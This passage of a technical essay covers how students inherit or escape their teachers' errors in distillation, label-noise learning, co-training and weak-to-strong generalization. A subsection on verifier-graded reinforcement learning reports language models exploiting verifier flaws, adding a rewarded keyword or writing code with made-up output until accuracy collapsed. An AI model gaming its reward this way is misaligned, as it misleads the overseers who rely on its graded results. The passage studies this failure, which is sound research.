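| Add to cart | 2.292 | 1.073 |

Adding an item to the cart predicts a purchase better than clicking on it, and the add-to-cart teacher got the highest score, but its student did worse than the click teacher's. The gap between the students is only 0.009, and the scores have no error bars, so it could be chance. The table is better evidence that a teacher's own score matters little for its student, because the click teacher scored far higher than the position teacher but their students scored almost the same. A student that learned from all three privileged teachers at once reached 1.112.

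Clicks can also help without a teacher. A model trained first to predict clicks from the query and title, and then on purchases, scored 1.077, close to the score of the click teacher's student.

Yang and colleagues' Theorem 2 offers an explanation for why more evidence can hurt. Suppose z contains only d_z of the hidden features that affect y, and v_z holds the weights of those features. The student's error is then, apart from a small remainder,

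d(σ² + ‖v‖² − ‖v_z‖²)/(n − d − d_z − 1) + d‖v_z‖²/(n + m − d − 1)

The part of y that z explains moves from the first term to the second, which has a much larger denominator. But the teacher must also estimate a weight for each added feature, which makes the first denominator smaller. Suppose the hidden features have weights 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, whose squares add up to 385, and the other numbers stay the same as before. The student's error is 68.5 with no privileged features, 32.1 with the nine strongest and 32.4 with all ten. The last feature explains only 1 unit of variance out of 610, so including it reduces the error by less than estimating its weight from 100 labels increases it.

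This effect is real but small, and it doesn't explain the Amazon result. A click and an add-to-cart are each one feature. In the formula, replacing a feature with a more predictive one always reduces the student's error, because it moves variance to the term with the larger denominator.

Yang and colleagues' other explanation fits better. A very predictive z lets the teacher reproduce even the random part of the labels, so its soft labels become almost as noisy as hard ones. To test this, they gave the student all of the ordinary features in the public data and created an artificial z that shared the label's random component. As they made z more like y, the student's score rose at first and then fell. When z equals y, the teacher just reproduces the raw labels. It also labels the unlabeled queries, but those labels are all negative and give little information about which document should rank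 higher.

*PG-SFT* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, cites this result along with several 2026 analyses that found problems with privileged teachers. One of these analyses concludes that more privileged information is not automatically better.

### Do the gains last?

Lopez-Paz and colleagues ran much smaller experiments when they introduced generalized distillation, including four simulations with 200 training examples and 50 ordinary features. In one, the labels were noisy and z was each example's exact distance from the true boundary. The student's accuracy rose from 88% to 95%. In another, z contained only the three of the 50 features that mattered, and accuracy rose from 89% to 97%.

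In both of these simulations z can be computed from x, so by the earlier definition of privileged information, z adds nothing about y once x is known. Instead, z helps the learner interpret x, because a teacher can learn a rule on one or three numbers from far fewer examples than a rule on 50.

In the remaining two simulations, z contained information that x lacked, and the student gained almost nothing. When x was a noisy copy of z, the student's accuracy rose from 68% to 70%, which was not statistically significant, while a model that kept z reached 90%. When the relevant features differed from one example to the next, the student's accuracy rose from 55% to 56%, while a model that kept z reached 96%.

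If z only helps the student learn to interpret x, the gain should disappear once the student has enough examples to learn this without help. Provodin and colleagues found this when they repeated the simulation with noisy labels. The distilled student scored 0.95 with 200 examples and stayed at that score with more. The ordinary student scored 0.87 with 200 examples, 0.92 with 500, 0.94 with 1,000 and 0.95 with 2,000. With three relevant features, the gain lasted until about 5,000 examples.

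They also repeated a test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in which the teacher saw images of 28 by 28 pixels and the student saw them shrunk to 7 by 7. The original experiment stopped after 50 epochs, when the student had a visible advantage, but this advantage disappeared when all the models trained for longer. Distillation did not save computation either, because the student needed a teacher that had already trained for 50 epochs.

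A test on data from a robot arm did worse. The original code divided the soft labels themselves by the temperature, so a high temperature pushed them toward zero. Provodin and colleagues got the best student by setting every teacher label to zero, so the reported improvement did not come from z. They believe the error was unintentional.

They then tried distillation on four real datasets, with a teacher that saw both x and z. In the shopping data, for example, z recorded clicks and additions to the cart, and y was whether the customer bought the item. The scores are averages over ten runs. For the shopping and heart-disease data, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For the other two datasets, the scores are percentages of correct answers.

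| Dataset | No teacher | Distilled student | Teacher with z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat buyers | 63.13 | 62.88 | 73.23 |
| Heart disease | 61.64 | 61.11 | 67.38 |
| Hazardous asteroids | 90.28 | 90.29 | 91.35 |
| Smoking and drinking | 69.05 | 69.09 | 73.08 |

The teacher was better on every dataset, so z was informative, but the student gained none of this advantage. TRAM, which shows z to part of the student's network during training, did no better.

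Provodin and colleagues conclude that there is no solid evidence, theoretical or empirical, that learning with privileged information works in realistic scenarios. Their results show that a strong teacher does not guarantee a better student. They also undermine the MNIST and robot-arm results and show that the simulated gains appear only in small samples. But their four tests used no unlabeled examples, and the teacher learned from the same labels as the student. Theorem 1 predicts no gain in that case, at least for linear models. The three health and asteroid datasets also have between about 90,000 and 900,000 records, which leaves little variance for better labels to remove.

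Provodin and colleagues attribute the improvement in Yang and colleagues' paper mainly to the unlabeled data. The teacher with only x counts against this, since it had the same unlabeled data and added little. Lopez-Paz and colleagues had found that unlabeled data mattered in their own test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. Distillation did not help a student with 300 labeled images until the teacher had written soft labels for all 50,000 training images. Provodin and colleagues did not repeat that test.

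More recent evidence from industry is positive, but the gains are small. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HME-PFD*, used distillation at Meta to predict whether someone who clicks on an ad will buy the product or install the app. Their privileged features include the time people spent on the advertised page, which is missing for many examples. During training, z determines which of several small sub-networks learns from the teacher on each example. The deployed model doesn't use them.

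Compared with no distillation, this reduced normalized entropy, a measure of prediction error, by 0.06% to 0.09% on one dataset and by 0.25% to 0.42% on another. Xu and colleagues consider gains of this size worthwhile at Meta's scale. But they report no error bars, and one version with four sub-networks instead of two was 0.49% worse than no distillation. The best version of their method was only 0.04% better than ordinary privileged features distillation.

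A more decisive test would be to hide most of the labels in one of Provodin and colleagues' large datasets and compare a teacher that has z with one that has only x. If the theory is right, the student should gain more from z as more labels are hidden.

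## What does a student learn from a teacher whose hidden evidence misleads it?

The teachers in the previous section were right on average, so a student with enough of their labels reached the best prediction that x allows. A radiologist who carries old diagnoses forward is not right on average. Suppose that, among patients with a certain kind of clear-looking film, 10% have edema today and 30% had it on an earlier scan, and that the patients in that 30% can't be identified from the film or their present condition. The radiologist writes "edema" for everyone in the 30% and labels the others correctly. She is wrong about 27% of these films.

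The student cannot tell which 27% of the labels are wrong, so it learns how often such films are labeled "edema", which is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. This is far above the true rate of 10% but still below one half. If the student has to choose, it answers "no edema" and is right 90% of the time, compared with 73% for the radiologist.

### The average label

For one kind of input x, the student has to give a single prediction g even though the labels vary. With squared loss, its expected loss is

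E[(t − g)² | x] = Var(t | x) + (E[t | x] − g)²

Only the second term depends on g, and it is zero when g = E[t | x]. Log loss gives the same answer. If m = E[t | x], the expected loss is −m log g − (1 − m) log(1 − g), which is lowest at g = m.

This holds for all Bregman divergences, a family of losses that includes squared loss and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has the same minimum as log loss. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) restates this result from earlier work. But the order of the two distributions in the Kullback–Leibler divergence matters. If half the soft labels are 0.99 and half are 0.5, ordinary training leads to their average, 0.745. Training with the divergence reversed leads to about 0.91, because confident labels then count for more.

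The teacher's label is the truth plus an error, t = y + (t − y). Averaging over all cases with the same x gives

E[t | x] = E[y | x] + b(x), where b(x) = E[t − y | x]

The term b(x) is the *inherited error*, the part of the teacher's error that x predicts. For the clear-looking films it is 0.27. The rest of the error, (t − y) − b(x), is the *unfittable noise*, which averages to zero at every x. If the radiologist wrongly labels one of these patients "edema", her error is 1, the sum of 0.27 inherited error and 0.73 noise. If she labels the patient correctly, her error is 0, the sum of 0.27 inherited error and −0.27 noise.

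The student's training labels therefore scatter around E[t | x] because the truth varies among inputs that look alike and because the unfittable noise adds further variation. The student cannot separate these two sources, and it averages over both.

### What more data can fix

As in the previous section's linear model, when a student fits d weights to n labels that scatter around their average with variance s², the scatter adds about d·s²/n to its squared error. For normally distributed inputs, *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) gives the exact figure, d·s²/(n − d − 1). It also proves that, whatever the distribution of the inputs, no method can guarantee less than d·s²/(n − d + 1) without prior knowledge of the weights.

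In one example, a student predicts severity scores from 10 features of a film, one of which records whether a pacemaker is visible. The true scores vary around the best prediction with a variance of 1. The radiologist's hidden evidence adds separate errors with a variance of 4 that nothing in the film predicts, so s² is 5. She also has the pacemaker habit from the first section, which adds two points to the score of one patient in 16. Averaged over all patients, the squared inherited error is 4/16, or 0.25.

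| Training films | Error from scatter | Inherited error, squared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.25 | 0.750 |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.25 | 0.300 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.255 |

The hidden evidence makes the scatter five times as large, so the student needs five times as many films to reduce it to a given level, while the inherited error stays at 0.25.

The choice between two teachers can therefore depend on the size of the dataset. Suppose one radiologist makes the unpredictable errors but treats pacemakers correctly, and another has only the pacemaker habit. With 100 films, the first radiologist's student has an error of 0.50 and the second's has an error of 0.35. With 10,000 films, the errors are 0.005 and 0.251. Someone who chose a radiologist based on a 100-film pilot study would pick the wrong one for a 10,000-film project.

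### Three teachers with the same accuracy

In classification, we can predict little about a student from its teacher's accuracy. Suppose inputs come in two equally common types, a and b. The true label is 1 with probability 0.95 on type a and 0.05 on type b, so the best possible student is right 95% of the time. Each of three teachers is right 80% of the time. Whether a teacher flips a label depends on the input x but not on the true label.

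| Where the teacher flips labels | Average label on a | Average label on b | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time everywhere | 0.77 | 0.23 | 95% |
| 40% of the time on b | 0.95 | 0.41 | 95% |
| 80% of the time on a recognizable half of b | 0.95 | 0.77 on that half, 0.05 on the other | 72.5% |

When the flips are spread evenly, the average label on a is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77. The student still answers 1 on a and 0 on b, so it beats its teacher by 15 points. When all the flips are on b, the student's probability on b is 0.41, which is badly wrong, but it still answers 0.

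In the last row, the student's answer changes to 1 on the affected half of b, because most of the teacher's labels there are 1. The student is right on only 5% of those inputs, so its overall accuracy is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 72.5%. This is below the teacher's accuracy because the teacher labeled about a fifth of the affected inputs correctly, while the student gives them all the majority label.

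The last two rows could describe the same teacher giving the same labels. Suppose hidden evidence misleads a radiologist 80% of the time on half of the type b patients. If x does not reveal which half, the student learns 0.41 for all type b patients and scores 95%. If x does reveal it, the student learns 0.77 for that half and scores 72.5%.

Even completely random label flips cause some inherited error. If the true label is 1 with probability p and the teacher flips labels at rate f, the inherited error is b(x) = f(1 − 2p). With a flip rate of 20% everywhere, this is −0.18 on a and +0.18 on b. Unlike errors in a severity score, a flip can only turn a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1, so flips pull every probability toward one half.

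With more than two classes, it also matters which wrong answer the teacher gives. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, corrupted labels in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. When 60% of the labels were wrong and the errors for each class went to five other classes, a network trained with CleanLab, a method that removes suspect labels, classified 81.7% of the test images correctly. When the errors for each class all went to a single other class, it classified only 21.7% correctly. The correct label, at 40%, was still the most common one for each class in the first case, but in the second a wrong label was more common, at 60%.

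*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) makes a similar point about squared loss. It constructs two situations in which the teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The difference depends on whether the student can represent the largest part of the teachers' error. The proofs cover only linear students, and the experiments are all synthetic.

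### Correct decisions and correct probabilities

The student with flips at 40% on b gets every decision right and some probabilities very wrong. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, explain when this happens. If the flips do not depend on the truth once x is known, and their rate f(x) stays below one half at every x, then

E[t | x] − ½ = (1 − 2f(x)) · (E[y | x] − ½)

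The multiplier is positive, so the average label falls on the same side of one half as the true probability. The correct decision stays the same, but the margin shrinks. At a flip rate of 40%, a margin of 0.45 becomes 0.09, so the student needs more data to be sure which side of one half the average label is on. In Menon and colleagues' bound, the student's excess error on the truth is at most 1/(1 − 2f) times its excess error on the noisy labels, where f is the highest flip rate, so the factor is five when f is 40%.

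This protection applies only to a cutoff of one half. Missing edema is usually worse than a false alarm, so a hospital may want an alert whenever the probability exceeds 20%. Patients of type b have a true probability of 5% and should not trigger an alert. But the student's estimate for them is 0.41 when the flips are concentrated on b and 0.23 even when they are spread evenly, so it raises an alert for every type b patient in both cases. Menon and colleagues show that getting the right alerts from noisy labels requires changing the cutoff from c to c + f(x)(1 − 2c), where f(x) is the flip rate for input x. A 20% cutoff becomes 0.32 at a flip rate of 20% and 0.44 at a rate of 40%. Correcting the cutoff therefore requires knowing the flip rate for each kind of input, which the training labels do not contain.

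The student's decisions are also less reliable when the teacher's errors depend on the true answer. Suppose 60% of patients with a certain film have edema, and the radiologist misses 30% of the real cases but never raises a false alarm. She is right about 82% of these patients. The average label is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which is below 0.5, so the student answers "no edema" for all of them and is right about only 40%.

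Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, derive the exact condition. Let p be the true probability, ρ₁ the rate at which the teacher misses real cases and ρ₀ the rate of false alarms. If ρ₀ + ρ₁ is below 1, the decision survives when

(ρ₁ − ρ₀) / [(2p − 1)(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)] < 1

In the example, the left side is 0.3/(0.2 × 0.7), or about 2.1, and the decision is wrong. If p is 0.95 and the radiologist is the same, the left side is about 0.48 and the decision is correct.

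A rougher rule uses only the teacher's overall error rate at x, which b(x) can never exceed. The decision is safe if the error rate is smaller than the distance between p and one half. Where the truth is nearly certain, the teacher only has to be right more often than not. At p = 0.95, the decision is safe if the teacher is wrong less than 45% of the time, but at p = 0.6 the rule guarantees nothing once the error rate reaches 10%.

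All of this assumes a student flexible enough to learn E[t | x]. A more limited student can still be safe if it chooses its rule by counting mistakes. If labels are flipped at the same rate f everywhere, a rule with true error rate r disagrees with the labels at a rate of f + (1 − 2f)r. This keeps the candidate rules in the same order, as *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains. At a flip rate of 20%, rules with true error rates of 5% and 10% disagree with the labels 23% and 26% of the time. The better rule still disagrees less often, but the gap shrinks from five points to three, so telling the rules apart takes roughly 2.8 times as many examples.

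Many limited students choose their rule in other ways. Cannings and colleagues tested linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell-shaped cloud to each class and draws a line between the clouds. One of their two classes made up only 10% of the data, and they flipped 30% of the labels at random, independently of x. Two more flexible methods came close to the best possible error of 7.0% as the data grew, but linear discriminant analysis did not. So many points from the common class carried the rare class's label that the fitted clouds were wrong. In this setup, the student's line falls so far into the rare class that it misclassifies about 84% of that class, compared with 54% for the ideal line.

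### When the student can seek out the mistakes

So far the inputs have been fixed. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes answers, an automatic checker called a verifier marks each one right or wrong, and training makes answers like those marked right more likely. The verifier acts as the teacher, but the student's answers determine which of the verifier's mistakes occur.

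*Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls a verifier's errors random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on another property of the answer, such as whether it contains a keyword. Random errors multiply the training signal by J, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), random errors mainly slow learning when J is positive, but accuracy degrades when J is negative. If the false-positive and false-negative rates are both 20%, J is 0.6, the same as the multiplier 1 − 2f for random flips.

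*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of error on two language models learning to add and subtract decimals. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed final performance. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format also only delayed learning, because the models could switch to another format.

Systematically rewarding wrong answers did more harm. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models added the word and mostly kept doing the arithmetic, but their accuracy levelled off lower. When the word was "python", they began to write code with made-up output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. When the verifier accepted answers that were close to correct, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps, because the models produced more and more near misses.

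With fixed labels, an inherited error affects only the inputs on which the teacher makes it. When the teacher grades the student's answers, a rare error can spread, because training makes the answers that trigger it more common. Egashira and colleagues found that performance could collapse even when the initial false-positive rate was very low. Their experiments used small models on one arithmetic task, with errors the researchers planted, so they show that collapse is possible but don't establish how common it is.

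### What withholding the evidence does not do

A student that never sees z cannot tell which cases the teacher got wrong, but it still learns her average error. Suppose half of all patients have a history of heart failure, unrelated to anything in the film, and the radiologist scores those patients two points too high. The student cannot tell who they are, so it learns to score everyone one point too high. The radiologist's scores differ from this average error by one point up or down, which is noise that the student cannot fit and that averages out. The student still ranks patients correctly because all its scores are too high by the same amount.

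The student cannot tell from the training labels that its teacher was misled. If 42% of certain films are labeled "edema", the true rate may be 42%, or it may be 60% with a radiologist who misses three cases in ten. Knowing how common edema is overall is generally not enough to tell which. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves this for teachers whose error rates depend only on the true class. In that setting, the labels determine the best decisions in general only if there are two classes and both are equally common.

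A second radiologist helps only if her habits differ from the first's. Li and Cai show that disagreements between teachers reveal how their errors differ but not the error they share. If every doctor in the hospital reads the patient's history first, they may agree with one another and all share the same bias.

Withholding z also removes whatever was right about it. For a student that has learned E[t | x], the change in squared error is

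teacher's error − student's error = E[Var(t | x)] − 2E[Cov(t, y | x)]

The first term on the right is the variance of the labels among inputs that look alike to the student. The second measures how much that variation follows the truth. The student beats the teacher only if the variance is more than twice the labels' covariance with the truth.

In an example from Li and Cai, the student does worse than its teacher when the hidden evidence is helpful and better when it is misleading. In the notation used here, x₁, x₂ and z are independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and the teacher's label is 2x₁ + x₂ + z. The student cannot use z, so it learns 2x₁ + x₂. If the truth is ½x₁ + z, the teacher was right to use z, and the student's mean squared error is 4.25, compared with 3.25 for the teacher. If the truth is −½x₁ − z, z misled the teacher, and the student's error is 8.25, compared with 11.25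 for the teacher.

The inputs and the teacher's labels are identical in the two cases, so collecting more of them cannot show whether the student gained or lost. Finding out requires some correct labels from another source. Li and Cai find that the number of correct labels needed depends on how much about the truth remains uncertain given the teachers' labels, not on how many features the student has.

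## What conditions make a teacher's mistakes unlearnable?

In the examples so far, we chose which of the radiologist's mistakes could be predicted from the film. Researchers have also looked for conditions on the data that determine this in advance. The oldest such condition comes from a method for classifying web pages.

### Two views of a web page

In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) wanted to recognize the home pages of university courses from very few labeled examples. A web page offers two kinds of evidence, or *views*: the words on the page and the words in links that point to it. They assume that either view would be enough to classify every page correctly, given enough labeled data. In *co-training*, a classifier that sees one view labels new pages for a classifier that sees the other. If the link classifier does the labeling, it is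 the teacher and the words in the links are z, while the page classifier is the student and the words on the page are x.

The theorem assumes *conditional independence*, written P(x | z, y) = P(x | y). This means that once the true label y is known, the teacher's evidence z gives no further information about the student's input x. For example, course pages with uninformative links would contain the same mix of words as other course pages.

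Suppose 22% of pages are course pages, and the teacher labels a page "course" whenever a link to it contains that word. This happens for 10% of pages, and 60% of those really are course pages. The teacher therefore misses 73% of course pages and wrongly labels 5% of other pages "course". Under conditional independence, these two rates are the same whatever words a page contains, so nothing on the page shows the student which course pages the teacher missed.

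A student that predicted the majority label would still reject every page, because 27% is less than half. Blum and Mitchell fix this by adding noise. If the trainer randomly changes 40% of the negative labels to positive, both error rates become 43%, and the majority label is correct for both kinds of page. When the error rates are unknown, the trainer can try many flipping rates and compare the resulting classifiers on held-out examples.

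The method works as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1. Let p be the share of positive pages, c the share that the teacher accepts, and q the share of accepted pages that are truly positive. With ρ₁ for the rate of missed positives and ρ₀ for the rate of false alarms, as before,

ρ₀ + ρ₁ = 1 − c(q − p) / [p(1 − p)]

This is below 1 whenever q is greater than p, so the teacher only has to do better than chance. With such a teacher and enough unlabeled pages, a student whose learning algorithm tolerates random label noise can reach any desired accuracy.

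If x does not settle the truth, conditional independence still gives a useful result. The average label becomes

E[t | x] = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) · P(y = 1 | x)

which is a straight line in the true probability. The student still inherits an error, since its probabilities are compressed and shifted, but it ranks all inputs correctly. As in the previous section, the labels alone do not reveal the right cutoff.

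In Blum and Mitchell's experiment, two simple text classifiers, one reading pages and the other reading links, started from 12 labeled pages and took turns labeling the pages they were most confident about. After 30 rounds, the page classifier's error had fallen to 6.2%, from 12.9% when trained on the 12 labels alone. The link classifier's error fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%, perhaps because links contain few words. Always answering "no" would have given an error of 22%. These figures are averages over five random splits of one collection of 1,051 pages.

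Blum and Mitchell at first find their assumption of conditional independence somewhat plausible, because the person who writes a page is usually not the person who links to it. But under that assumption, the unlabeled pages alone rule out all but four ways of dividing pages into two classes. The four are the right one, its reverse, and the two that put every page in the same class. They take this as a sign that real data are unlikely to satisfy the assumption.

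Conditional independence is even less likely to hold for the radiologist, because she sees the film as well as the old scan, whereas the link classifier never saw the page's words. Even if the scan were conditionally independent of the film, she could still misread certain kinds of film, and the student could learn those mistakes. Her label, not only her extra evidence, has to be independent of the film given the truth.

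### Passing confidence from one view to the other

A much weaker condition came in 2004 from Balcan, Blum and Yang, in *Co-Training and Expansion*. They consider only the positive examples. Let S₁ be the examples that the first classifier confidently accepts and S₂ those that the second confidently accepts. The data are *ε-expanding* if, for every choice of S₁ and S₂,

P(exactly one is confident) ≥ ε · min[ P(both are confident), P(neither is confident) ]

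If both classifiers are confident about 10% of the examples and neither about 85%, exactly one is confident about the remaining 5%, so ε can be at most 0.5. One classifier can teach the other only on those 5%, and co-training would stall without them.

Conditional independence is an extreme form of expansion. When it holds, even a tiny group of positive examples that the teacher is confident about is a random sample of positive examples in the other view, so one round of training is enough. With ordinary expansion, confidence may spread only a little in each round. Balcan and colleagues give an example in which the data form clusters in each view, and each cluster in one view occurs with only three clusters in the other. This badly violates conditional independence, but if the clusters are connected well enough, repeated rounds eventually reach all the positive examples.

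The weaker condition on the data requires a stronger one on the classifiers, which must never be "confident but wrong". Balcan and colleagues give a rough analysis of what happens when they are, supposing that the two views disagree about a small share of examples. Mistakes then spread by the same route as correct labels. Early on, the classifiers' coverage of the positive examples grows exponentially while the purity of their confident set falls only linearly. Once they have covered most positive examples, purity can fall quickly. So expansion alone does not protect a student from mistakes the teacher is confident about.

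### When the teacher uses the same input

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) use expansion differently in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their teacher, like the weak models of Burns and colleagues, has no extra evidence, and they ask why students often don't copy all of its mistakes.

In the main example, the teacher classifies film reviews by counting two words. It labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise leaves it unlabeled. A student that sees only word counts can reproduce the teacher exactly by giving these two words large weights and ignoring all others. This is harder for a student built on SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents texts with similar meanings similarly. For example, the teacher labels a hostile review positive if it calls the film "an incredible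 waste of time", but labels many close paraphrases of that review negative. A student that gives paraphrases the same answer can't reproduce the wrong label without also getting those paraphrases wrong.

Lang and colleagues call the paraphrases of a review its neighbors. Their expansion condition says that any large enough set containing a share s of the correctly labeled reviews must have neighbors among more than a share c·s of the mislabeled ones. It only has to hold for sets that a student of the given type could produce. For a student that never changes its answer between neighbors and fits the teacher's labels well enough, they prove that within each class

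student's error ≤ student's disagreement with the teacher + α(1 − 3c/2)

where α is the teacher's error rate. Without expansion, c is zero and the last term is just α. As c grows the bound falls, and it can end up well below α. They also prove a version for students that give most inputs the same answer as most of their neighbors, which is more realistic.

On real reviews, the student improved on the teacher in one class but not the other. Among the negative reviews that the teacher labeled, the teacher mislabeled 11% and the student 4%. Among the positive ones, the teacher mislabeled 33% and the student 35%. Both student figures are its worst in five runs. The measured expansion was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones, and a tighter version of the bound predicted student errors of at most 5% and 37%, respectively. The bound was therefore below the teacher's error only for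 negative reviews, the class where the student improved.

This result comes from a single task, and the measurement has limits. Lang and colleagues generated neighbors with a paraphrasing model and GPT-4, and they searched for the worst-expanding set with a heuristic because an exact search is intractable. They also needed true labels to know which reviews the teacher had mislabeled, so someone who has only the teacher's labels cannot run the check. Still, one student copied the teacher's mistakes perfectly, while another trained on the same labels partly corrected them.

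### Teacher noise outside the shared features

In linear models, the amount a student copies can be calculated exactly. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, consider a teacher that learned from n labeled examples with noise of variance σ². It predicts from d_w features of the input. The student predicts from d_s features and learns from N examples that the teacher labeled. The overlap between the two sets of features, k, is 0 if they have no direction in common and equals the smaller of d_w and d_s if one set contains the other. For normally distributed features, the variances of their predictions are:

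- teacher: σ² · d_w / (n − d_w − 1)
- student: σ² · [k + (d_s/N)(d_w − k)] / (n − d_w − 1)

After training, the teacher's weights are slightly wrong on all its features. The student can represent the errors on features it shares with the teacher, so it copies them however many labels it gets. The errors on features only the teacher sees act like random noise in the labels, and their effect on the student shrinks as the number of labels grows.

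Suppose the teacher has 200 features, the student has 100, and N is 2,000. If they share 10 features, the student's variance is about 10% of the teacher's, and if they share 90, it is 48%. More labels would reduce these figures to 5% and 45% at best.

In this model, the best case is a small overlap between the teacher's features and the student's that contains what is needed to predict the truth and little else. Some overlap is necessary because if the two sets of features are uncorrelated, the teacher and student cannot both predict the truth well. The squared errors of their best possible predictions add up to at least the variance of the truth. Dong and colleagues illustrate their result with a car's brand, which a student might recognize from the logo and a teacher from the body design. But brand determines both, so logo and design are correlated, and this correlation counts as overlap.

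The simulations barely test this case. Under the stated settings, the true signal has an average variance of about 0.0003, compared with label noise of 0.01, so the runs mostly measure how well the student removes noise. The results match the formulas closely. With an overlap of 10, the student beat its teacher and, for moderate n and large N, also beat the same student model trained directly on the n noisy labels. With an overlap of 90, it still beat its teacher but not the directly trained model. When the label noise was about as small as the models' approximation errors, the student sometimes failed to beat its teacher.

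Dong and colleagues also had a fixed image model learn from five different teachers to estimate ages in 23,708 photographs of faces. The share of the gap that the student recovered was closely related to the overlap and to the number of features, which gives the theory some support outside simulations.

### Splitting the teacher's error

Dong and colleagues deal mainly with errors from the teacher's limited training data. Li and Cai give a formula for errors of any kind, as long as the student's training amounts to a *projection*. In a projection, the student can represent a fixed set of functions, closed under addition and scaling, and learns the one closest to its labels in mean squared error. Ordinary linear regression with unlimited data is an example.

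Let f be the true function and e the teacher's error, so that the teacher's labels are f + e. P is the operation that replaces a function with the closest one the student can represent, and Q gives what is left over, so e = Pe + Qe. Write ‖e‖² for the average of e² over all inputs. The two parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem the teacher's squared error is ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖². Finally, let A = ‖Qf‖², the error that the student would have even after training on true labels. Then

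student's error = A + ‖Pe‖²

gain over the teacher = ‖Qe‖² − A

The student learns only the part of the teacher's error that it can represent. Its total error is that part plus A, the error caused by its own limitations. In the earlier example from Li and Cai, A is 2 and the teacher's error of 5 consists of a part of size 4 and a part of size 1. If the student can represent only the smaller part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it can represent only the larger part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than the teacher's.

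The split is exact only when the learning method is a projection. For other linear methods, such as stopping training early, the formula has an extra term that can be positive or negative. Li and Cai's simplest example is a student that learns to predict half of the label it is given. If the true label is 1, the student predicts one half when a perfect teacher labels the example, but correctly predicts 1 when the teacher wrongly labels it 2.

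### Hiding an input and limiting a student

Li and Cai's formula also covers evidence that only the teacher sees, as the following derivation shows. They prove it for any real Hilbert space, a space in which lengths and right angles are defined. The finite-variance functions of x, z and y form one such space. We assume the student can represent exactly those that depend on x alone. The function of x closest to a label t in mean squared error is E[t | x], so conditional expectation is a projection onto the student's functions.

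With the truth y in place of f, every term in the formula becomes familiar. Pe is E[t − y | x], the inherited error b(x), and Qe is the unfittable noise. A is the average variance of y given x, the uncertainty that the input leaves open. The formula then reads:

student's error = E[Var(y | x)] + E[b(x)²]

gain over the teacher = E[Var(t − y | x)] − E[Var(y | x)]

The second line is the previous section's formula for the change in squared error, rewritten. For the clear-looking films, where the inherited error was 0.27, the student's squared error is 0.09 + 0.27², or about 0.163. The radiologist's squared error is 0.27, so the gain is 0.107.

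Hiding an input and limiting the student's representation are therefore two cases of one formula, and most real students face both limits. The two limits behave differently as the student gets stronger. Suppose a teacher's squared error of 5 has three uncorrelated parts: 2 depends on hidden evidence that x does not predict, 2 depends on fine details of x, and 1 depends on simple features of x. Suppose also that x leaves 1 unit of uncertainty about the truth, and that a small student that misses the fine details adds 1 more to its own error.

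| Student | A | Inherited error, squared | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, uses simple features | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Large, uses all of x | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The large student understands the input better but does worse, because it can also represent more of the teacher's mistakes. The teacher's rule was hard for Lang and colleagues' SentenceBERT student to imitate, which protected it from the teacher's mistakes. A larger model that could fit the rule easily might lose this protection. But no amount of extra capacity lets a student inherit the part of size 2 that depends on hidden evidence, because the student's input does not contain that evidence.

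### Traces of the hidden evidence

This protection depends on x revealing little about z, but hidden evidence often leaves traces in x. A patient with a history of heart failure may have an enlarged heart, a pacemaker or surgical wires on the film, so a student can partly reconstruct the history that misled the radiologist. If her error averages zero over all patients, the student inherits the share of its variance that x can explain. Suppose the error has a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.5 with the best prediction from the film. The student then inherits a mean squared error of 0.5² × 4 = 1. A stronger student is limited only by what x contains, including traces that no human reader would notice, so a larger model may partly recover hidden evidence that a small one could not.

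### Memorizing the noise

The formulas with E[t | x] also assume that the student averages over many similar inputs, but a real training set is finite, and no two X-rays in it are identical. A large neural network can have enough parameters to reproduce every training label, including those that no function of x would predict on new patients.

Unfittable noise is harmless only if the student averages over enough examples. At one extreme, a student copies the label of the single most similar training film. It labels 37% of the clear-looking films "edema", whether or not the patient has it, and its error rate on these films is about 40%, compared with the radiologist's 27%. Taking the majority label of the 11 most similar films lowers the student's error to about 25%, and using 101 films brings it close to 10%, the limit as the number of films averaged grows.

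More labels from the same teacher make it harder for a student of fixed size to memorize each label and easier for it to learn their average. The alternative is *regularization*, which restricts the student so that it tends to learn simpler functions. Dong and colleagues call suitable regularization crucial for keeping a student from overfitting its weak teacher. Stopping training early is a common form. A linear model trained by gradient descent from zero first fits the directions in which the inputs vary most, and only later fits the small variations it would need to memorize individual labels.

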